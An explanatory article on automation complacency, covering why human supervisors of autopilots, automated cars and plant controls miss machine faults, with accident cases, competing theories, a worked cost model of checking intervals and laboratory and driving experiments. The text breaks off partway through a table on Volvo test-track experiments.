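# Automation complacency: why people who supervise machines miss machine errors, and whether the Toyota pedal cases are an example

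## What automation complacency means and how people came to supervise machines

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automated system to check it too rarely, so that they miss its faults or see them too late. The idea comes from aviation, where it developed alongside the autopilot, and accident investigators now also apply it to cars.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself around a set route in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the automated driving system, and to take over if the system went wrong. About 19 minutes into the run, with the car traveling at 45 mph, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her correctly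 or predicted her path. Uber had also designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator. The operator was looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her.

These details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of her phone, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and faulted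 Uber for doing too little about that risk. The video from inside the car shows where she was looking. It's plausible that she looked there because the car had been driving itself well, but that is an inference, and drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too.

### From operating to supervising

The Tempe operator was doing supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person watches, ready to step in. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes the supervisor as checking and adjusting the automation from time to time. It contrasts this with shared control, where person and machine work on the same task at the same time, as when a steering wheel nudges the driver's hands toward the middle of the lane while the driver steers. A supervisor may have to take the task back with very little notice.

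Airliners made this change early, for reasons given in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum by Wiener and Curry (1980). Cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what pilots did by hand. Accident statistics attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to "human error", which tempted designers to take the human out of the task. Automatic systems could also save fuel by flying more economical climbs and descents. Jet fuel had risen from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979, and an analysis of one large US airline found that saving 3% of its fuel could raise its profits by 23%. Automation saved wages too. According to FlightGlobal, it allowed airlines to fly wide-bodied aircraft without a flight engineer for the first time.

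Some of the safety gains were large. The ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm if, for example, an aircraft is descending too fast near the ground. After Congress mandated it in 1974, crashes into terrain fell sharply, although pilots complained about its false alarms.

Wiener and Curry described the control of a flight as a set of nested loops. In the innermost loop, a yaw damper makes corrections that are usually too quick for a human. The next loop holds the aircraft's direction, which either the pilot or the autopilot can do. Navigation comes next, followed by occasional decisions such as diverting to another airport, which they expected pilots to keep making. As machines took over the inner loops, the pilot's work shifted toward setting goals and watching the machines.

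Wiener and Curry thought much of this applied to air traffic control and nuclear power stations too. In a power station's control room, automatic controllers hold pressures and temperatures at set values while operators watch panels and alarms. On a ship's bridge, an autopilot holds the course and an officer checks the position. Drivers began supervising machines later, with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road.

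In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E running on Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, hit a car stopped in its lane in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the other driver. The Ford was going about 74 mph, according to Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*, which draws on NTSB material. Its driver spent nearly all of the last five seconds looking at the central screen. He never braked, despite two alerts in the last 30 seconds to watch the road. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the NTSB named drivers' overreliance on automation as a contributing factor in both this crash and a second BlueCruise crash eight days later in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, so that crash is weaker evidence about automation.

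Wiener and Curry noted that papers on automation almost always begin by praising humans as flexible backups for unforeseen events, then concede that humans are poor monitors who often miss critical signals. Both statements seemed right to them. It follows that automated systems keep a person to handle problems once they occur, but also rely on that person to notice the problems, which people do poorly.

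### The word "complacency"

Aviation had well-known examples of automation complacency before the term was defined. On December 29, 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew leveled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot and began checking the bulb. While they struggled to put the lamp fitting back together, the autopilot disengaged and the plane began a slow descending spiral. A chime warned of the change in altitude, and a Miami radar operator who had seen the descent asked the crew a vague question. They never noticed the descent, and the plane crashed in the Everglades. *Improving aircraft safety* (Harris, 2014) says this happened "because no one was actually flying it".

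On April 15, 1976, NASA opened a confidential system through which anyone in aviation could report less disastrous lapses. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, about 62% of them from pilots and other aircrew. Staff removed the names and classified each report. Billings and colleagues warned that the aviation community might not fully understand automation's potential to cause serious problems.

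Complacency became one of the categories. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, two psychologists who reviewed the research in 2010, trace its definition to the 1976 coding scheme. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes the definition as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition describes a state of mind, which a coder has to infer from a short written account by someone who already knows how the episode ended.

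The word spread anyway. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* lists a talk whose title begins "Complacency - It Kills". Wiener and Curry reproduced a letter from a manager of flight training who had seen a tendency to "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The tendency showed when they went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, and the airline doubled their en-route training time. The observation is useful because the manager was close to the work, but it is one person's account with no comparison group, and the manager did not separate a loss of practice from a change of attitude.

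In the title of a 1981 seminar paper, Wiener questioned whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, attributes to that paper a passage saying that experience, training and knowledge all "contribute to complacency". If so, the same qualities that make a pilot good also explain the pilot's failure, and it's hard to see what evidence could count against that explanation. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation-safety encyclopedia, reports a similar objection from critics, who think the word replaces one large, vague term with another and gives investigators the illusion of having found a cause. Wiener called for experiments, which took some time to arrive. In the best known, from 1993, volunteers watched an automated system for faults while doing other tasks by hand.

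### A working definition

To run experiments on complacency, researchers needed a definition based on what they could observe. Parasuraman and Manzey found that most definitions in the literature shared three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this has a directly observable effect on performance, usually a fault that the person misses or catches late.

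The later definition improves on the 1976 wording mainly by leaving out self-satisfaction. An experimenter can count how often a person looks at a dial and how many faults they miss without knowing how the person felt.

The main difficulty is setting the standard for how often an operator should check. Suppose an operator has a whole panel of instruments to watch and looks at one gauge every 30 seconds. The operator will miss a 10-second fault on that gauge two times out of three. If 30 seconds is the best interval the operator can manage given everything else on the panel, those misses aren't complacency. So a missed fault alone doesn't show whether the operator was complacent. Someone also has to work out how often a good supervisor would have looked, and in many real jobs nobody has.

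Looking more often doesn't always help people catch a machine's error. Billings and colleagues describe a five-minute failure of radar data processing at Miami's air traffic control center in May 1976. The indicator that should have shown the display had frozen also failed, so the screens would have looked normal even to controllers who watched them constantly.

Because the definition requires a visible effect, it excludes a driver who reads messages for ten miles while the car steers faultlessly, but includes one who does the same and hits something. Accident files therefore contain only the lapses that coincided with a fault. They are evidence that complacency happens, but a poor guide to how often.

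The Tempe crash fits the definition fairly well. The operator's job was to monitor, which required steady attention to the road, but she looked away for long stretches. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The definition doesn't explain why she looked away.

### Situation awareness, out of the loop and automation bias

Three other terms come up often in this research. *Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Gawron credits the engineer Mica Endsley with dividing it into these levels. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver passing a parked sports car. The driver sees that its front wheel is turned, understands that the car might pull out, and gets ready to brake. A driver who sees the car but misses the turned wheel lacks situation awareness at the first level.

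A supervisor is *out of the loop* when they have lost situation awareness or skill because the machine does the work. For example, someone who has driven to a friend's house twenty times by following a phone's directions may not know which road they are on or how to get home if the phone dies.

There is better evidence that supervising automation reduces people's awareness than that it erodes their skill. In a 1958 laboratory study that de Winter and colleagues describe, people practiced holding a model plane level and on target against disturbances. When they returned one to two years later, they did worse for the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of practice, which shows that skills fade without use. Showing that automation makes working operators lose their skills would take a long study in which one group agreed to give automation up, and few such studies exist. Supervising also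 doesn't always reduce awareness. In several driving experiments, people with a reason to stay attentive knew more about the traffic around them with the automation on, probably because it freed some of their attention.

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated aid's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. An example is a writer who sends a letter with "form" where "from" belongs because the spell-checker underlined nothing. A single lapse can easily be both complacency and bias, because complacency is about how often a person checks the machine and bias is about what the person accepts from it.

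Investigators face the same overlap when they assign causes. Gawron describes a study by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in NASA's reporting system. Failure to monitor was the leading problem with situation awareness, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. Gawron's example of distraction is the Eastern crash near Miami, which others often cite as an example of complacency. Both labels are defensible, since the crew were busy with a bulb and were also counting on the autopilot to hold their altitude.

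### The electronic throttle and the Toyota cases

Some automation gives its user nothing to supervise. In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine, and pressing the pedal pulls the valve open. Electronic throttle control replaces the cable with sensors, software and a motor, though the pedal works much as before for the driver. Sensors measure the pedal's position, and the engine computer works out how far the valve should open and drives the motor to that point. Another sensor measures the valve's actual position, and the computer corrects any difference. Because no mechanical link remains, the computer can also open or close the valve without any movement of the driver's foot, as cruise control requires.

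Starting in 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports of unintended acceleration, and a long argument followed over whether floor mats, sticking pedals, driver error or the electronic throttle had caused it. People often cite the cases as a lesson about trusting machines, but whether they are examples of automation complacency is in dispute, partly because it is unclear whether the drivers were monitoring an automated system.

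## Theories of why attention leaves a reliable machine

The definition of automation complacency describes what supervisors do but not why they do it. Researchers have proposed several explanations since the early 1980s, and these lead to different remedies. Shorter watches should help if supervisors stop checking a machine because long watches tire them out, but won't help much if they stop because checking has never turned up anything.

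### The job that automation leaves behind

One of the most cited explanations is that the job itself is the problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the problems with its human operators worse. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but designers also make mistakes and can only automate what they know how to automate. Operators are left with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

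Taking over from an automatic system is hard because skills fade. An experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may control the plant like a beginner. The takeover will also probably come when something has broken, so the operator will need to take unusual actions when least able to do so.

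The operator will also know too little about what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act in the first minute of an emergency has not had that time.

Bainbridge called monitoring an impossible task. Companies install a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more into account, so the person can't check in real time whether it is applying its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the person should overrule the computer.

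Automatic controllers can also hide a fault by correcting for it until they can't correct any more. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, gives an example from 1985, when one engine of a Boeing 747 failed at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The aircraft began to yaw, and the autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate. The pilots were concentrating on the falling airspeed, and the autopilot gave them no explicit sign of how much it was correcting. When the captain finally disconnected it to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived until he regained control at 9,500 feet. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

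On her account, the human side of the problem gets worse as the machine gets better. Frequent alarms give operators regular practice, which they lose when the plant almost never needs them, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply a similar argument to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training, and neither pilots nor airlines knew about the software that pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents, so even attentive pilots couldn't monitor it.

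Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. It also includes a contrary anecdote about operators who kept paying attention. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators, who were bored or proud of their skill, switched the process to manual.

### The decline of vigilance

Bainbridge based her claim about attention on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.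 Her conclusion is a bit stronger than Mackworth's result, which showed only a decline in detection.

Some plants require operators to log readings so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought alarms had to do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults. Someone then has to notice when an alarm fails, as the frozen-display indicator at Miami's air traffic control center did in 1976.

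Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. One common view is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed instead that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit the workload. On their theory, a driver with almost nothing to do has less attention available in an emergency than a moderately busy driver, even if both are looking at the road. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. If so, training and motivation cannot produce a supervisor who never lapses.

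A decline in vigilance alone would make supervisors worse over the course of a watch whether or not they trusted the machine, even if they had nothing else to do. This explanation fits a night watch on a ship's bridge better than the Uber crash in Tempe, where the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and the operator had a phone. The best-known complacency experiments also gave people other tasks, which competed with monitoring for their attention.

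### Trust and competing tasks

The model in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review centers on how tasks compete for a person's attention. The person's trust in the automated task helps determine how often they look at it. Each time the machine works, trust rises a little and the person looks a little less. Because the machine usually works, looking less rarely causes harm, so nothing corrects the habit. A fault should break the cycle, at least for a while, but only if the person notices it.

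Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, use an older distinction between trust based on a machine's past performance and trust based on understanding how it works. A driver's trust can be quite shallow, because a car that has performed well can earn a great deal of trust from a driver who has no understanding of how it works.

Their driving-simulator experiment shows the cycle fairly clearly. Twenty students each drove 17 runs of about three minutes behind another car, with adaptive cruise control keeping the distance. Sometimes the car ahead braked too hard for the cruise control to handle, and the student had to brake. The first three runs had no warning system. In the next seven, an alert sounded whenever the car ahead braked hard. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked hard and no alert sounded.

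On the third run, before they had any alerts, the students took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake. By the tenth run, with the alert, they took 1.29 seconds. When the alert failed, they took 2.63 seconds, a second longer than they had without the system. For half of them, the alert failed again on the next run. This group had taken 3.25 seconds at the first failure but took only 1.73 at the second, so they had apparently gone back to watching the road themselves. This didn't last, and the students' ratings of the system recovered quickly once correct alerts resumed.

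Strictly speaking, these students showed automation bias, because they took the alert's silence as a sign that they didn't need to brake. But their reliance grew while the alert performed well, dropped after a failure and then returned, as the trust model predicts. The main limitation is that the car ahead braked hard far more often than cars do on real roads. Drivers who meet such an event once a year have much more time to grow reliant, and the experiment can't show how much worse they would do.

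Inagaki and colleagues also wrote the cycle into a computer simulation. The simulated driver starts out vigilant. After a run of perfect performances by the cruise control (they suggest 10 or 20), the driver drops one level, first to relaxed with moderate trust and then to relaxed with complete faith. The lowest level is an inactive state in which the driver doesn't respond to alerts. Coming uncomfortably close to the car ahead moves the driver up a level, except from the inactive state, which is permanent. The researchers assumed these rules, so the simulation is useful for comparing designs but isn't evidence that people behave this way.

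Trust may also explain less than it seems to. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) separate overtrust, a mistake in judging the situation, from overreliance, a mistake in choosing what to do. A driver who believes that the car will always brake for a stopped truck has misjudged the machine. Another driver knows that the car might not brake but reads a message anyway, because it is interesting and a crash seems unlikely. Correcting beliefs about the car could help the first driver, but the second already has accurate beliefs.

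### What people learn from a machine that works

In the trust model, attention drifts away gradually. Harvard psychologist Ellen Langer described a process that can start at the first encounter. When people meet something in a setting that gives them no reason to question it, they tend to form a fixed idea of it and not re-examine it later. She called this *premature cognitive commitment*. In a 1981 experiment, Benzion Chanowitz and Langer had people read about a made-up perceptual disorder. People who had little reason to think it applied to them, and were later told they had it, did worse on a test than people who had thought about it from the beginning.

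Automation researchers borrowed Langer's idea because a machine that works perfectly from the first day gives people no reason to question it. If the idea applies, the first hours with a machine should matter more than later ones, and people should watch a machine more closely if its reliability varies from the start. The 1993 experiment compared steady with varying reliability, and its results support the second prediction.

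The results from the driving simulator fit both theories. The students went back to trusting the alerts soon after a failure. Langer's idea suggests they would, since they had already had seven good alerts. The trust model makes the same prediction because the alerts had started working again. An experiment to separate the two theories would need drivers whose first alert failed.

Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky used a computer model to explain complacency as a result of learning in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). They thought researchers already understood when complacency happens and how to prevent it, but had no strong psychological theory of it. A connectionist model is a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the links between them. Roughly, when the network does a task itself, it strengthens the link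 between a signal, such as a drifting gauge, and the response of correcting it. When a machine makes the corrections, the network instead learns to do nothing while the gauge drifts. After enough of this training, it also does nothing when the machine fails.

The model reproduced the decline in monitoring and the effects of varying the machine's reliability, making the task more complex, and periodically returning control to the operator. Experimenters had already found all of these effects, and reproducing a known result is weaker evidence than predicting a new one. Still, the model shows that complacency doesn't have to involve an attitude, because a person could learn not to respond to a gauge without ever coming to believe that the machine is trustworthy. If that happens often, asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they will check it.

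### Looking without understanding

Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness separates noticing, understanding and anticipating, so it covers people who look at the machine and still don't know what is going on. Someone who controls a machine by hand has to read its state, work out what the state means and act, and they can see from the result of each action whether they were right. A supervisor can skip all of this while the machine works. De Winter and colleagues add that supervisors may check only a little of the information about their surroundings and the automation. They can therefore lose track of which function the automation is carrying out, which researchers call a loss of mode awareness.

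Inagaki describes a crash of this kind near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilot of an Airbus A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but hadn't selected the right mode, so the computer treated his entry as an order to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The crew didn't notice until the last second that they were descending much faster than they intended, and the plane hit a mountain.

A closer look at the instruments could have saved the aircraft in Strasbourg, but in Toulouse two years later, the pilots knew that something was wrong. They were testing how the autopilot of an Airbus A330 handled an engine failure just after takeoff. The autopilot had calculated how to level off at 2,000 feet based on the climb rate with both engines running, which was 6,000 feet per minute. When the crew reduced one engine to idle, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet per minute, and the autopilot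 kept raising the nose to get back to the original rate. The pilots couldn't tell what the autopilot was doing or why, and the captain disconnected it too late to prevent a crash. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation, since the purpose of the flight was to watch the autopilot.

Endsley's theory therefore predicts some errors that more frequent checking won't prevent. It also predicts that supervisors will sometimes be able to report what a display shows but not explain what it means. Researchers can test this by freezing a simulation partway through and questioning the person. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people working with full automation understood the situation less well than people working by hand, although they took in the basic information about as well. This method measures what people can recall when asked, which may differ from what they would use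 in an emergency.

### When rare checking is the right choice

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki questioned whether supervisors who rarely check a machine are making a mistake. They proposed judging supervisors against an optimal observer, who takes into account how often the machine fails and how serious its failures are. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they objected that calling behavior complacent blames the operator for missing signals when the fault may be poor design.

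A worked example shows how much this can matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from Moray and Inagaki. Suppose that each check of a machine costs the supervisor an amount c, because it takes attention from other work. Faults arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and each second that a fault goes unseen costs L. A supervisor who checks every T seconds spends c/T per second on checking. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it waits T/2 seconds on average, and unseen faults cost λLT/2 per second. The total cost per second is:

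c/T + λLT/2

Checking less often makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2c/(λL)).

Now take c = 1 and L = 50, and compare two machines, one of which fails 1/100 as often as the other. Suppose a fault causes damage unless the supervisor sees it within 3 seconds.

| | Less reliable machine | More reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
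| Average time between faults | 10,000 seconds (about 3 hours) | 1,000,000 seconds (about 12 days) |
| Best interval between checks | 20 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Share of faults seen within 3 seconds | 15% | 1.5% |
| Faults missed per million seconds | 85 | about 1 |

Both supervisors check at the best rate for their machine, and the second misses about one fault in the time that the first misses 85. Judged by the share of faults caught, however, the second would look ten times worse. If the second supervisor checked every 20 seconds like the first, the total cost would be about five times higher, nearly all of it from checking. Under Moray and Inagaki's definition, a supervisor could still be called complacent for checking the better machine every 1,000 seconds, which would make the total cost 2.6 times the minimum.

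A weakness of the formula is that it assumes damage grows steadily with each second. Suppose instead that the damage comes all at once at the 3-second deadline, and let K be the loss from missing a fault. For any interval T of 3 seconds or more, the total loss per second is λK + (c − 3λK)/T. It is best to check every 3 seconds if 3λK is larger than c, and never to check if it is smaller. With a fault every million seconds, checking every 3 seconds is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than about 333,000 times as bad as making a check.

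For a driver, 333,000 glances at the road is not a lot. If each one costs one cent's worth of effort, or $12 an hour, together they cost about $3,300, far less than a fatal crash. So Moray and Inagaki's objection is strong for someone watching a panel of gauges where a fault can wait a minute, but much weaker for a driver whose car might steer toward a barrier.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best checking strategy for a flight simulation used in experiments, in which one of several tasks is automated. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This contradicts the first version of the example above but fits the second, where the best interval stays at 3 seconds as long as checking is worthwhile. Whether an operator counts as complacent can therefore depend on the choice of cost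 function.

The researchers then applied their model to data from an earlier experiment. People who used constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient as the machine kept working, so the researchers took this as evidence against complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring. But the participants may still have been learning to do the tasks together, which could have hidden a growing neglect of the automated one.

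### Is complacency only a label?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism, that words like "complacency" don't explain anything. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods criticized dividing up work using lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argued that such lists miss the main effects of automation, because it changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines.

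Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that people mistake for a scientific one. They repeated the criticism that the word swaps one vague label for another. They added that nobody can prove a folk model false, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant to describe. In an accident report, for example, if the only evidence that a crew was complacent is that they missed a descent, complacency can't explain why they missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers pay less attention to states of mind, which they can only infer, and more to how people perform.

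Parasuraman replied in 2008 with two other engineering psychologists, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, citing many experiments on each. They argued that researchers can measure these states through behavior, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can tell them apart from performance. That answers the charge of circularity, at least in principle, because an experimenter can measure trust before a fault occurs and use it to predict who will miss the fault, and the prediction can turn out wrong. But the three concepts they defended did not include complacency, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example.

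The reply is more convincing for laboratories than for accident investigations. Researchers can test the idea because the theories in this section make different predictions, and in the case of the sampling model, they tested an explanation based on complacency and found that it fit badly. But an investigator usually arrives after the event, with no measure of trust and no record of how often the person used to look. Even in Tempe, where investigators had a video of the operator, they had to infer why she looked away.

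Dekker (2015) later argued in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that the vocabulary does harm outside research, because pilots and other practitioners now face accusations of "losing situation awareness" in investigations, court cases and inquests. He thinks researchers who call their terms only convenient tools for measurement are avoiding responsibility for this. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on his article, replied that he doubted the whole concept because he had assumed one approach to it, which treats the person as a part that breaks. The commentary argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. For the 1972 Everglades crash, that would mean examining the roles of the altitude chime and the radar operator as well as that of the crew.

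## Experiments on people monitoring automated systems

In most experiments on complacency, people watch an automated system that researchers cause to fail at planned times, and the researchers record who notices and how soon. They know when each fault began and what was on the screen, so they don't have to work out afterwards what people could have seen. They can also change one condition at a time, such as how often the machine fails or what else people have to do.

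### Watching a machine while doing other work

The best-known experiment is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). People did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered a drifting marker back onto a target, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watched engine gauges for faults. A computer did most of this last task by detecting and correcting faults, but people had to notice and respond to any it missed.

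The researchers varied the computer's reliability, meaning the share of faults it caught. For some people, reliability stayed at either 88% or a little over half throughout. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions.

When the computer's reliability was constant, people noticed 33% of its failures, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they noticed about 97% of the failures whether or not reliability varied. The two experiments had 40 participants in total.

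The 97% result shows that the gauges weren't hard to read. The other tasks can't be the whole explanation, because people whose automation varied in reliability did the same tasks and still noticed most failures. Complacency seems to require both competing tasks and a machine whose reliability doesn't change. This is roughly what the trust model predicts, and it fits Langer's idea that people stop re-examining something that gives them no reason to question it.

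These results help to explain an earlier experiment that found no complacency. In 1989, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with or without a computer aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed once early and once late. People who had the aid were somewhat slower to respond to its first failure, but overall they monitored about as well as people without it. Monitoring was their only task, as it was for the people in 1993 who noticed 97% of failures.

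The gauges' distance from the center of the screen, where people were steering the marker, doesn't fully explain the missed failures. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the center, and people whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly. In a related experiment, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the steering task, which put them almost directly in people's line of sight. This didn't solve the problem either, so having a gauge in view doesn't guarantee that people will attend to it.

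Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that experts are also susceptible to complacency and that practice alone doesn't remove it. Gawron describes a related experiment by Victor Riley, who let people hand one of two simple tasks to an automated system. When he tested pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing. The experiment measured whether people used the automation, not how often they checked it, but it suggests that professional experience with automation doesn't make people abandon a faulty system quickly.

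Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. To measure this, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman wrote a 20-item questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automation, such as cash machines. In 2001, Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students, who then spent two 40-minute sessions on the same three kinds of task as in the 1993 experiment. Students who scored above the middle of the group were worse at noticing the automation's failures, but they were also worse at steering the marker, which they did by hand. The students' scores correlated strongly (0.71) with their scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The complacency questionnaire may therefore partly measure how absent-minded people are.

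### When the machine fails only once

In the 1993 experiment, people had many chances to learn that the computer made mistakes. Of the 16 faults in every ten minutes, the more reliable version missed two and the less reliable version missed seven.

Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in 1996 that was closer to real work. The automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, either in the first ten minutes or in the last ten. Some people only monitored the system, while others also did the steering and fuel tasks. People with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure, and they missed it more often late in the session than early.

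In the 1993 experiment, people might have noticed the computer's mistakes early on, decided they were unimportant, and concentrated on the other tasks, which would be a simpler explanation than complacency. That can't explain the result with a single failure, because people had no earlier failures to judge by. The drop late in the session also fits the vigilance research described earlier, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from growing trust and how much from time on watch.

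Single-failure experiments are rare, partly because they need many participants. Each session shows only whether one person noticed one failure. If 75% of people would notice a failure under one condition and 50% under another, researchers need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If they include 20 failures per session, they need far fewer people, but those people will soon expect failures.

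### Where air traffic controllers looked

Complacency is defined as missing faults because of checking too rarely. Counting missed faults doesn't show how often people checked, so researchers also have to measure where people look.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a plan under which pilots would choose more of their own routes and share decisions with controllers. A computer aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were going to come too close together. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload.

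The second experiment used 20 controllers and an inaccurate aid. Controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict when they had no aid than when the aid failed to point it out. The researchers also tracked the controllers' eyes and found that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who detected it.

This is some of the most direct evidence that looking less leads people to miss faults, and it comes from professionals, but it is fairly weak. The difference between working with and without the aid wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). The controllers always worked with the inaccurate aid last, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. The researchers didn't set how much each controller looked at the radar, and those who looked less may have differed in other ways, such as being less skilled at dividing their attention.

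Other experiments link trust to how often people check a machine. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found in 1996 that people running a simulated plant monitored an automatic pump less when they trusted it more. In 2016, Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues found that people who reported more trust in a simulated automated car checked on it less often. These results support the first step of the trust model, in which trust reduces looking. The controllers' eye movements support the second step, in which less looking leads to a missed fault.

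### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Driving is a hard case for the trust model because a driver may have only a second or two to respond. In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues put 20 people in a driving simulator with a fully automated highway lane. When another car merged in front of them and the automation failed to respond properly, only half took control. In a 2018 experiment by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, drivers supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and had to detect dangerously positioned vehicles. As the drive went on, they detected fewer of these vehicles and reacted more slowly.

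Results on where drivers look are less consistent. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation, and some found that their workload was about the same as in manual driving. Because of these mixed findings, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis.

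In 2018, researchers at Volvo Cars tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road was enough. On a test track in Sweden, 106 Volvo employees who didn't work on automated driving each sat in the driver's seat of an SUV that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an obstacle, either a balloon shaped like a car or a full garbage bag. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching it. The driver could also have seen the obstacle briefly from a bend about 11 seconds earlier.

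The team ran three experiments, and gave drivers more help each time:

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders during the drive | What happened at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise the car | None | The car braked by itself. 6 drivers steered away, and only 1 of them did so before the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits | To look at the road | 5 drivers hit it |
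| 3 | 60 | 30-minute class on the car's limits | To look at the road; half also had to keep their hands on the wheel | 16 drivers hit it |

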